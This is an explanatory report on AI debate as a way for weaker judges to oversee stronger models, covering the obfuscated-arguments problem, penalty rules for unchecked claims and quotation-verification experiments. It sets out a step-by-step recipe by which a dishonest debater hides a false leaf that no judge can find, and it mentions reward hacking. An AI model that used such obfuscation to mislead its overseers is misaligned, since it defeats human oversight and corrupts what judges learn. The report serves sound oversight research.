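# Scoring penalties for unverified and unverifiable claims in AI debate

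## AI debate and the problem of errors nobody can find

AI debate is a method for training or evaluating AI systems. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them, a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem with human ratings. Developers shape AI systems partly by having people rate their outputs, but the ratings become unreliable once the work is too hard for the rater to check. Most people can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but very few can tell whether a proof thousands of pages long contains a mistake, so training on most people's ratings would reward proofs that merely look right.

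In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making brief statements until they reach a limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater is trained to win. The debaters are usually copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as chess and Go programs do. After training, users can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

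All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, liars lose more often than they win, and training pushes both copies towards honest answers. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject and judge.

### From a large claim to a small one

In a debate, the debaters narrow the dispute until what remains is small enough for the judge to check, so the judge does not have to settle the original question. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues work through a toy case in *Writeup*, their account of debate research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the other says eight. The first debater has to break the claim into parts, and says that five of the nine are no larger than 10. The opponent knows that the right number is four and objects to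 that part. The first debater then says that two of the five are above 5, and the opponent says one. A judge who could not have counted the primes up to 20 can still see that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10.

A smaller claim offered in support of a larger one is a *subclaim*. Splitting subclaims repeatedly gives a tree ending in *leaves*, and a debate follows one path from the top of the tree to a single leaf. This keeps debates short, since twenty halvings reduce a claim about a million numbers to a claim about one. Irving and colleagues proved that with ideal play, and a judge capable only of quick checks, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge never looks at most of the tree, and the reason to trust the unvisited branches is that an opponent who knew of an error in one of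 them would have taken the debate there.

In less tidy subjects, the debaters narrow the dispute through something more like an interrogation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one model writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one library call, the first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. A person can look up the version without reading the rest.

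The first debate experiment used no language. Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six non-blank pixels, and it was correct 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. They then had an honest player and a liar, each committed in advance to a digit, take turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the classifier. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This result is encouraging, but neither player could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which ones to show. Debaters who use words can make claims that the judge has no way to check.

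### Completeness and soundness

A working set of debate rules has two properties, both taken from the study of proofs in computer science. *Completeness* means that an honest defender of a true claim can win, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that the defender of a false claim cannot win against an honest opponent.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines completeness and soundness as probabilities. A protocol has completeness c, above one half, and soundness s, below one half, if the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least c when the honest debater defends it, and accepts a false claim with probability at most s when the honest debater attacks it. The dishonest debater may use unlimited computing power, while the honest debater has a fixed computing budget. The gap between c and s can be small because developers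 can run the debate many times and take the majority verdict. If c is 0.6 and s is 0.4, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right about 98% of the time.

Completeness fails when the judge rejects a true claim (a false rejection), and soundness fails when the judge accepts a false one (a false acceptance). Either property is trivial to get without the other. For example, a judge who rejects everything never accepts a false claim but is useless. This matters for every rule in this report because a penalty makes the judge reject more claims.

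### Arguments that neither debater can fault

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so an opponent can always find the branch that contains the error. Real debaters can't always do this, and the OpenAI team ran into this problem when it tested the game with people.

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. People who understood the physics stood in for highly capable models, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges who did not know the subject to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Free-form debates did not meet that target. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, steered the discussion away from their weak points, and used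 a phrase such as "the iceberg" in one sense to defend one step and in another to defend the next. The team then introduced stricter formats, which included a small penalty for choosing where the debate goes next and a right to question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later exchanges.

One problem remained after the repairs. Beth Barnes, arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes, used Bernoulli's principle (faster flow goes with lower pressure) to defend the wrong answer that one jet reaches farther. As the honest debater, she was sure this was mistaken, because without friction a difference between the jets would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but she could not say which step of the argument was wrong. Under the team's rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

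A counting problem shows how a debater can hide such an error. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only within short intervals and must estimate anything longer. A liar who overstates a total by 1,000 can put 500 of the excess into each half, then 250 into each quarter, and so on. The opponent knows that the total is wrong, but neither half looks worse than the other at any split. After twenty halvings there are about a million short intervals, and roughly a thousand of them contain an error. The opponent, who can follow only one half at each split, reaches an interval with an error in about one in a thousand debates.

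In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An *obfuscated argument* supports a conclusion that both debaters know to be false. A small number of its steps are flawed, but neither debater knows which ones, and the argument is too large for any simple search to be likely to find one. The honest opponent can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. The textbook example uses a number such as RSA-2048, which a quick test shows to be composite without revealing its factors. The opponent knows that the argument as a whole is flawed, but the judge can check only parts of it.

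Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for building such arguments:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, true or not.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Make sure it is substantial enough that, if it is false and you may assume it anyway, it helps your case.
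4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Do the same again for what you now have to defend.

After many rounds, the liar has an advantage because either the claim now under dispute is true, or the liar has collected substantial falsehoods that can be used as assumptions in the debate, and almost anything follows from them.

The experimental evidence for obfuscated arguments is weaker than the theoretical evidence. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and that honest arguments on the same questions were also long. But in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect. They had written a number of these arguments and found them convincing on review, but had not systematically asked other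 experts to look for the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made a stronger claim than Barnes did when they wrote in 2025 that obfuscation had "emerged naturally" in that work. In theory, a dishonest debater can use little computation to split an easy question into hard ones, leaving the opponent with a search that no feasible amount of computing will finish. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, still describe the problem as a major obstacle to provably correct debate.

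### One false leaf in 1,024

Formal logic gives the simplest example of an argument whose error nobody can find. In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. A dishonest debater who has to defend a false claim F picks some statement A that, as far as either side can tell, has an even chance of being true. The debater then claims both "A" and "A implies F", which together entail F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody in the debate knows which. If A is true, the false claim is "A implies F", and if A is false, it is "A".

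When the opponent asks for support, the debater splits each claim again, using two more coin-flip statements, B and C. The claim "A" rests on leaves 1 and 2, and "A implies F" rests on leaves 3 and 4:

1. B implies A.
2. (B implies A) implies A.
3. C implies (A implies F).
4. (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F).

| Truth of A | Truth of B or C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| A false | B true | 1 |
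| A false | B false | 2 |
| A true | C true | 3 |
| A true | C false | 4 |

Each row has a probability of one quarter, so each leaf is equally likely to be the bad one.

The clumsy form of leaves 2 and 4 prevents extra false leaves. If the debater had supported A with plain "B" and "B implies A", a true claim would have rested on a false leaf whenever A was true and B false, and the opponent would have had an extra error to find. In the version that Barnes and Christiano use, a true claim splits into two true claims and a false claim splits into one true and one false, so a false claim leads to one false leaf however far the splitting goes.

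Ten rounds of splitting produce 2^10, or 1,024, leaves. A judge with time to check 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. An even chance requires 512 checks. One more round doubles the number of leaves but adds little work for the liar, because a debater writes out only the claims along the path the debate takes.

The 98% of cases in which the judge finds nothing are the damaging ones, because the judge would also find nothing if F were true and all 1,024 leaves were sound. After twenty clean checks, a judge who started at even odds should therefore be about 50.5% confident that F is true.

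### Why a penalty looks like the remedy

The liar wins under the original rules because they place the burden of proof on the opponent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that in classic protocols a debater who cannot identify a flaw loses, so an argument that nobody can fault wins. The natural fix is to reverse the burden and penalize a debater for any claim the judge can't check. The judge might count such a claim as false, deduct points for it, or award the debate to the other side. In the logic example, the liar would have to answer for 1,004 unchecked leaves, and a strategy that carried almost no penalty would carry a severe one.

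The honest debater has unchecked leaves too. Writing out the whole argument in steps that a person can follow would remove them, but only if the argument is short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that it often won't be, because a model may reach a correct answer by efficient shortcuts when the version people could check step by step is too long for it to produce. A debater who defends a true claim with 1,024 sound leaves, before a judge who can check 20, also leaves 1,004 unchecked. A penalty per unchecked claim therefore lowers that debater's score by exactly as much as the liar's. Such a penalty improves the judge's verdicts only if something in the argument, or in how the two debaters behave under the penalty, makes it larger for the liar.

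## False, unverified and unverifiable claims, and how each may be counted

Whether a penalty costs a liar more than an honest debater depends on which defect in a claim it targets. There are four candidates:

- A claim is *false* if it is wrong, whether or not anyone in the debate knows.
- A claim is *unsupported* if the debater who made it gave no reason or evidence for it.
- A claim is *unverified* if the judge did not check it in this debate, whether or not the judge could have.
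- A claim is *unverifiable* if this judge cannot check it within the debate's budget, even with the debaters' help.

In the debate about primes, the first debater's figures imply that there are four primes from 11 to 20. The debaters then argue about the smaller numbers, so this claim stays unsupported and unverified. It is true (11, 13, 17 and 19), and the judge could have checked it in a minute.

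A penalty for false claims works only when a check exposes the falsehood, and in the 1,024-leaf argument twenty checks do that about 2% of the time. A penalty for unsupported claims misses almost all obfuscated arguments, because the debater supports every claim with two more until the debate runs out of turns. A penalty for unverifiable claims seems to fit the problem best, but a judge usually can't tell whether an unchecked claim could have been checked. In practice the judge will penalize unverified claims instead, including the true claim about 11 to 20.

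### Unverifiable by whom, and with what

Whether a claim is unverifiable depends on who the judge is, what resources the judge has, and what kinds of evidence the rules allow.

Suppose a debater multiplies two 100-by-100 matrices (tables of numbers) and reports the product. Redoing the work takes a million small multiplications, while one run of a randomized test called Freivalds' check takes about 30,000. The judge picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies the second matrix by it, multiplies the first matrix by the result, and compares the answer with the reported product times the same list. A wrong product passes each run at most half the time, so it passes five runs at most about 3% of the time. The judge can verify the product with this test but might never finish without it.

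Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, modelled this dependence for a person reviewing the claims of a single AI system, with no opposing debater. In their model, the reviewer's chance of doing a check correctly depends on the effort spent, the difficulty of the check and the reviewer's expertise, and fatigue limits the number of rounds. In their matrix example, five randomized checks met the targets for both false acceptance and false rejection, while direct multiplication with the same total effort did not. They assumed the difficulty figures, so the example shows that small checks can succeed where one large check fails, but not how often this happens with real reviewers. Small checks help only if each has a decent chance of exposing an error. In another of their examples, a conference organizer checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule.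 If one of 200 requirements is broken, twenty such checks miss it about 90% of the time.

The problems a judge can settle depend on the format of the debate as well as on the judge's ability. In theory, according to Irving and colleagues, a judge limited to quick checks can settle only problems in NP by judging answers directly. These are problems whose solutions come with a proof short enough to check quickly. With two ideal debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano reported that letting debaters question a copy of their opponent extends the same judge's range to NEXP, where even the proofs may be exponentially long. They also found that most of this gain disappears when the debaters have realistic computing power. The judge can then trust only conclusions in MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to write out in full.

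Rules about evidence can also make an easily checked claim unverifiable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions before a weaker AI judge. They told the judge that nobody had a calculator, a search engine or any way to run code. A judge with a calculator can check the product of two eight-digit numbers in seconds, but a language model without one may well get it wrong.

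### Four honest claims that are hard to check

A debater may rely on a **long calculation**, such as a simulation with a billion steps. The judge can check any single step but not all of them. If the calculation has a shortcut test like the one for matrices, or the rules let the judge rerun the program, the judge can verify the result. Otherwise the result is unverifiable, even though the debater can produce a complete record of the work.

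A **judgement learned from many examples** is harder to deal with, because there may be no record to produce. Barnes and Christiano hypothesized that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step, and generalizing from data. Debate is built for step-by-step reasoning. Experts can be justified in 90% confidence far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson can verify at every step. A radiologist who has read 50,000 scans may recognize a tumour without being able to say which features gave it away. If a penalty forbids hunches, the radiologist has to construct a step-by-step argument that played no part in the diagnosis, and may be less sure of that argument than of the diagnosis. Alternatively, the judge could see the radiologist's track record on past scans with known outcomes, and so verify the source but not the claim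 itself.

Someone has usually already checked a **result cited from expert literature**, but the judge can't repeat the check. Kenton and colleagues instructed their judge to accept facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but to rule a solution incorrect if it relied on a more advanced theorem, paper or competition solution without a complete proof. They gave the judge a sensible reason, which was that the solver might cite results that do not exist. But the instruction also covers real theorems, and it conflicts with another instruction in the same prompt to base the verdict on whether the final answer is correct. A solver who reaches the right answer by citing a real advanced theorem without proving it should lose under the first instruction and win under the second.

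**Private information** makes a claim unverifiable when the judge lacks access to the evidence. For example, one debater may have seen a patient's file that would settle the point but that the judge is not allowed to open. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, raise a related case in which each debater has only an imperfect view of the facts. They think it especially relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant a person would enjoy. An opponent cannot contradict a claim about something it has never seen, whereas in the other three cases it may still be able to contradict the claim.

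### Three ways to count an unchecked claim

Every debate leaves some claims unchecked, so its rules need a default for how to count them. The judge can treat an unchecked claim as true, treat it as false, or ignore it. Adding up a long list of numbers is a standard example for comparing the three.

Suppose the list has 1,024 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. Without help, the judge would need 1,023 additions to find the total. One debater states a total and splits it into a sum for the first half of the list and a sum for the second. The judge checks that the two sums add up to the total. The opponent disputes one half, the debater splits that half, the judge checks the new split, and so on. After nine splits the dispute concerns two numbers on the list, and the judge adds those. Suppose all ten of the judge's additions came out right. Nine subtotals, one from each split,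 remain unchecked.

If unchecked claims count as nothing, the judge knows only the sum of two of the 1,024 numbers, and that the nine subtotals would give the stated total if they were right. It therefore knows almost nothing about the total. If the question were whether the total is odd or even, the judge could verify all but one of the numbers and still have no idea of the answer.

If unchecked claims count as false, the judge rejects the total because of the nine unchecked subtotals. It would reject any other total for the same reason, including the right one. When two debaters defend different totals, both fail, and something other than the arguments has to decide the winner.

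If unchecked claims count as true, the judge accepts the total, trusting the opponent to have attacked any wrong subtotal. No other default lets the judge settle the question with ten additions instead of 1,023. Kovařík and Carey used the same reasoning to leave lies out of their model, in which a judge can verify only one basic fact per debate. An opponent could point to a lie, the judge could test it, and the liar would be penalized. A single check can therefore deter lying in every claim, as long as the judge might test any of them.

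That reasoning requires an opponent who knows which claim is false and wants to expose it. Early in training, neither debater may be good enough to do this, and even a good debater cannot find the false claim in an obfuscated argument. Barnes told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raises all the relevant criticisms.

An unopposed claim deserves trust only to the extent that its author could have defended it in the remaining turns, so a claim made in the last turn deserves no trust for having gone unopposed. Debaters who know when the debate will end can save their weakest claims for the final turn. Ending the debate at a random point prevents this.

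If a judge gives unverified claims no weight, debaters do better by not explaining their answers. Suppose one debater says a total is 92 and refuses to split it, while the other says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41. The judge can't confirm 50 or 41, so the second debater gains nothing by offering them and has given its opponent two more claims to attack. If the first debater also chose its answer first, the judge has a reason to side with it, because whoever chooses first can take the right answer and leave the opponent a wrong one. The judge then decides from prior opinion, and neither side has a reason to explain its answer.

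The table applies the defaults to the 1,024-leaf arguments from the previous section, where the judge starts at even odds and checks 20 leaves at random.

| An unchecked leaf counts as | All leaves sound | One leaf false | What the default rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Always accepted | Accepted about 98% of the time | Claims that the opponent can't refute |
| False | Always rejected | Always rejected | Arguments short enough to check in full |
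| Nothing | Judge about 50.5% confident | The same, except when a check finds the false leaf (about 2%) | Saying little and relying on the judge's prior opinion |

None of the three separates the sound argument from the flawed one by more than the 2% that the checks themselves provide.

### When silence counts as agreement

Competitive debating goes further than letting a judge trust unchecked claims. An argument that the other side does not answer counts as conceded, and a team that "drops" an argument cannot contest it later. An unchecked claim therefore hurts the opponent, whereas a penalty would hurt the debater who made it. The rule also rewards making many claims, because a debater who makes ten quick ones forces the opponent to answer all ten, and even the weakest counts as established if the opponent runs out of time to answer it.

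In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models held 60 debates on six policy motions. The debaters' prompts warned that "Dropped arguments are considered conceded", but the AI judges were given a milder rule. For each dropped argument, a judge was to assess its strength as if the other side had answered it, then ask how much the silence weakened the side that dropped it. This may be a good combination, since the threat pushes debaters to respond while the judges remain free to dismiss a bad argument that nobody answered. The study was about the debaters' confidence and did not test these rules.

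Its main finding does bear on any default that relies on opponents to object. The models put their chance of winning at 73% on average before they had seen any opposing argument, and at 83% by the last round. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning. Debaters who misjudge their chances this badly are also likely to misjudge which claims to concede and which to contest, so a judge can infer less from their silence than the default requires.

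### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Lawyers separate two questions that a default rule tends to merge. The *burden of proof* determines who loses if nobody shows anything, and the *standard of proof* determines how much the side with the burden has to show. In an American civil case the claimant usually has to show the claim is more likely true than not, while in a criminal case the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The criminal standard lets some guilty people go free because the law treats convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. Designers of AI debates similarly have to weigh rejecting true claims against accepting false ones.

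Counting unchecked claims as true puts the burden of proof on the opponent, and counting them as false puts it on the claim's author. Neither default determines how much evidence is needed to meet that burden. A rule might require support for every claim but accept very weak support, or it might presume claims true but drop that presumption at the first small doubt.

Zhang and colleagues set the burden and standard of proof separately. The burden is on the AI system, because the reviewer rejects a claim if the budget runs out before a verdict. The standard is a threshold fixed in advance, and the reviewer accepts a claim only once the evidence from passed checks crosses it. A single failed check ends the review in rejection.

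Raising this standard by adding checks catches more false claims, but each check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the AI system may answer badly or the reviewer may make a mistake. If both perform correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim's guaranteed chance of acceptance is 82% after ten rounds and 67% after twenty. In simulations with a second AI model as the reviewer, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how often human reviewers make mistakes.

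The standard for a single step also has to be much higher than the standard for the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano wrote out partial trees of honest arguments for their physics questions and had around 30 claims with less than half of a tree written. They found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the leaves, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Even 99% may not be enough. If an argument needs 60 independent steps, a judge who is 99% sure of each should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion.

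Burdens of proof can also be unequal without anyone intending it. Prasad and Nguyen wrote explicit burdens for both sides into their motions and told the judges to hold both to the same standard, but the side opposing the motion still won 72% of the debates. They call this bias unexplained. Most of the motions proposed a change to existing arrangements, so the judges may have expected more from the side that wanted the change, but the study did not test this. Kenton and colleagues' prompts explicitly set unequal burdens. The judge has to reject a solution that cites an advanced result without proof, but has no matching instruction for a critic who does the same.

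### What the penalty falls on

Once a judge decides to penalize a claim, the penalty can apply to the claim, the whole argument, or the debater's score.

Courts often penalize only the claim itself. American federal rules generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, partly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The jury never hears the excluded statement, so it counts for nothing, and the rest of the case continues. How much this hurts the side that offered it depends on that side's other evidence. Similarly, a debater with three independent reasons for an answer can lose one and still win, but a debater whose argument is a chain of three steps needs all of them.

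Under Kenton and colleagues' rule on citations, one unproved advanced result makes the entire solution incorrect, even if the solver also gave a second derivation that did not need it. Every version of their judge's prompt contained this rule, with or without a critic, so their comparisons do not measure its effect. Li and colleagues also treat the argument as a whole, because their guarantee covers only problems that are stable enough overall.

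A penalty on the score doesn't change the verdict, so a debater can win the debate and still receive a lower reward. Kenton and colleagues deducted points from critiques and rebuttals in proportion to how far they ran over a word limit, and replaced a player's entire reward with −1 if its output broke the required format. The OpenAI team also applied a small penalty of this kind for steering the debate.

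In the number-adding debate, a debater can state the right total while giving a subtotal for the first half that is 3 too high and one for the second half that is 3 too low. If the judge rejects the total because of this mistake, it rejects a true answer. Deducting from the debater's score would penalize the mistake without rejecting the total.

The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives the points. In Kenton and colleagues' game, the judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes it wins, less any deductions, and the critic's reward is the share the solver loses. If the judge rules a solution incorrect in all eight votes because of an unproved citation, the critic gets the full reward. Points deducted for a long rebuttal go to nobody. When the opponent receives the points, it has a reason to object to every claim the judge can't check, including claims it believes.

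## Requiring evidence the judge can check

Under an evidence requirement, a debater's claim counts only if it comes with something the judge can check. This requirement applies when the debater makes the claim. The defaults in the previous section apply later, if nobody has checked it. Researchers have tested matched quotations far more than any other version of this requirement. A debater supports a claim about a text by quoting the text, a program searches for the quoted words, and the judge sees whether the program found them.

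### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) ran such debates at New York University with people in every role. Only the debaters read the source, a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge saw a question about the story and two answers, one right and one plausible but wrong, and each debater defended one. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. Twelve of the nineteen participants were undergraduates on the university's debate team.

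Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted quotations from the story in yellow, so the judge knew they were word for word. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty to hear more. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the wrong answer half the time.

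In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models, which put their quotations between markers. A program removed punctuation and capital letters, looked for an exact match in the story, and labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. Quotations without markers got no label. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The labels follow an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). In that experiment, an innocent slip was enough to make a quotation unverified, and the judge's instructions also ruled out anything in ordinary quotation marks.

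The table shows how often judges picked the right answer.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | No debate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 50% (chance) | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 50% (chance) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

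With human debaters, the ten-point gap between debate and consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it disappeared when GPT-4 argued. Human debaters quoted 362 characters of new text per round, while the AI debaters quoted 127, and 35% of the text the AI debaters quoted had already been quoted.

The largest gap in the table, 76% against 54%, overstates debate's advantage. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in that experiment sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right half the time, so the 54% mostly reflects a gullible judge. Michael added that a later experiment with a better-calibrated judge still favoured debate. Radhakrishnan found a smaller gain, with the judge right 77.7% of the time after training, against 67% for a judge who saw only the question and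 the two answers.

In all three studies, the check covers only quotations. A debater can still write "the captain never trusted her" without quoting anything, and the judge decides how much weight to give the claim. Khan and colleagues told their debaters to point out when an opponent offered no direct quotations, which leaves enforcement to the other debater. Most of the human judges seem to have enforced the rule themselves, since 81% of the sixteen who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

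### What a match proves

Matching a quote against the story proves that the words are there, but it doesn't check their context, what the debater left out, or what the judge infers from them. Suppose the question is whether a character called Mara sabotaged her ship, and the story contains the sentence: "I cut the fuel line," Mara told the guards, hoping they would let her brother go. A debater who quotes only "I cut the fuel line" gets a verified label, and the judge never learns that Mara was lying. The debater can also leave out a later scene in which the captain confesses, or accurately quote a line saying that Mara had the only key to the engine room and let the judge draw the wrong conclusion from it.

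Exact matching also accepts some quotes that distort the source. If a program checks only whether a run of words appears in the text, a debater could quote "Mara cut the fuel line" from "Nobody believed that Mara cut the fuel line." A program that removes punctuation would also accept a question quoted as a statement.

An opponent who has read the story can answer all of this by quoting the rest of the passage, but a judge facing a consultant can only ask questions. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters (402 characters against 362), yet judges made more mistakes with consultants. In 52% of those mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the figure was 74%. Their judges often could not tell whether a consultant was hiding contrary evidence or none existed.

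The requirement also makes it harder for honest debaters to defend some correct answers. Khan and colleagues reviewed all 161 wrong verdicts that their human judges gave in the final test. In 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained a decisive one, a problem that better debaters would fix. In 26%, however, the right answer was hard to show with quotations at all, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so the difficulty of showing the answer with quotations played a part in roughly 3% of all debates. That is a small share, but the researchers had filtered the questions for clear, agreed answers.

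Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but such arguments are hard to build about a short story. Their human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, fewer than 1,000 characters, and each debater could search the whole text for something that contradicted the other. An opponent facing the 1,024-leaf argument has no such text to search.

### Citations, and debates with nothing to quote

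In debates about topics other than fiction, debaters usually cite sources instead of quoting a document that the rules treat as the truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of debate with 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as how well homemade cloth masks filter compared with surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false, both citing sources that the researchers supplied. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones.

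Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage in final accuracy was large for judges with mainstream views (71% against 56%) and not statistically significant for sceptical ones (69% against 64%). Consultants could also cite reference sources, but they still misled judges. In the 140 sessions where a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% of judges still had the right answer at the end. A citation is weaker evidence than a matched quotation, because the judge has to trust that the source supports the claim or go and read it.

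Khan and colleagues tried debate on general-knowledge and reasoning tests, where there was no hidden text to quote, and found that it did not help a weaker AI judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions similarly disappointing results from Google DeepMind. A newer test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), used two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters, also without a hidden text. Human judges who were not experts in the subject corrected their judgments through debate, but the weaker AI judges did not. Debate can therefore help people without matched quotations, but these may matter more when the judge is a model.

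One reason may be that a program does the matching. A weak AI judge that has to check claims itself may not do so. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classified the reasoning behind verdicts on programming problems as either real verification or one of several shortcuts. For two of the weaker sets of models, shortcuts accounted for 92% to 100% of the false acceptances. The most common shortcut was to restate the other model's claims as if that verified them. Requiring checkable support for each claim does little if the judge only repeats the claim.

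### Has anyone tested the requirement by itself?

No AI debate experiment appears to have compared debates with and without an evidence requirement while holding everything else constant. The comparisons of debate with consultancy keep the requirement in both conditions, so they measure the effect of adding an opponent.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing this requirement. They ran debates and consultancies in which the experts could offer only quotations, only arguments, or both. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because an expert defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did much better with quotations alone than with both, so unrestricted arguments helped the dishonest expert even alongside verified quotations. But the experts wrote new texts for each condition, and judges in the arguments-only condition had less information about the story as well as a different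 rule. The result therefore combines the effect of what judges learn from the quotations with the effect of how they treat claims without them.

In another test, they took finished debates on 150 questions and relabelled one side's verified quotations as unverified, leaving the text unchanged. With the first version of the judge's prompt, accuracy barely moved, so the AI judge was ignoring the labels. With a stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were relabelled and low when the right side's were. So a model can follow the rule, but only with careful instructions. The relabelled quotations were genuine, however, so the test measures whether the judge obeys the labels, not how much the rule helps when the labels are accurate. Even with the stricter prompt, the judges sometimes believed unverified quotations.

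*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), one of two studies outside debate with cleaner designs, had three AI judges look for errors in the same answers with and without the source text. Without it, the judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text of an error-free answer as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% with it. The best model without the source did worse than a middling one with it. A judge who can't see the evidence therefore can't reliably tell which claims lack it, and a penalty based on such a judge's complaints would often fall on honest debaters.

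*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that reviews research papers by checking their claims against the literature, the experimental design and the code. When its developers removed the check of experimental design, the rate of false support (accepting a claim that the evidence does not support) rose from 6.8% to 12.7%, while coverage rose to 80.2%. Changing only the rules for turning evidence into a verdict, with the same claims and evidence, also affected how reliable the verdicts were.

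Debate researchers could easily copy that last comparison. They would give one judge the same transcripts twice, once with instructions to disregard unquoted claims and once with instructions to weigh them freely, and report false acceptances and false rejections separately. A second version would let debaters train under each rule, since a liar who knows that only quotations count will learn to quote misleadingly.

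### Errors and gaps in a written proof

A mathematical proof can provide its own evidence without quoting a story, because a competent reader can check each step. The difficulty is how to treat a step that the reader can neither confirm nor refute. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) gave an AI grader separate instructions for wrong steps and unsupported ones. One model writes a solution to an International Mathematical Olympiad problem, the grader reports the solution's faults, the model revises it, and the cycle repeats.

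A *critical error* is a step that breaks the logic, either a fallacy or a false statement such as 2 + 3 = 6. The grader explains the error, skips everything that depends on it, and checks any independent parts of the proof. A *justification gap* is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. The grader explains the gap, assumes the conclusion is true, and checks whether the rest of the proof follows.

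The scheme uses two of the defaults from the previous section. While reading, the grader treats an unsupported step as true, so one gap near the start does not hide a fatal error near the end. In the verdict, the grader counts the step against the proof, because it is instructed to pass a solution only if every step is rigorously justified. The author can then fill the gap. Kenton and colleagues' judge, by contrast, rejected a solution outright for one unproved advanced result.

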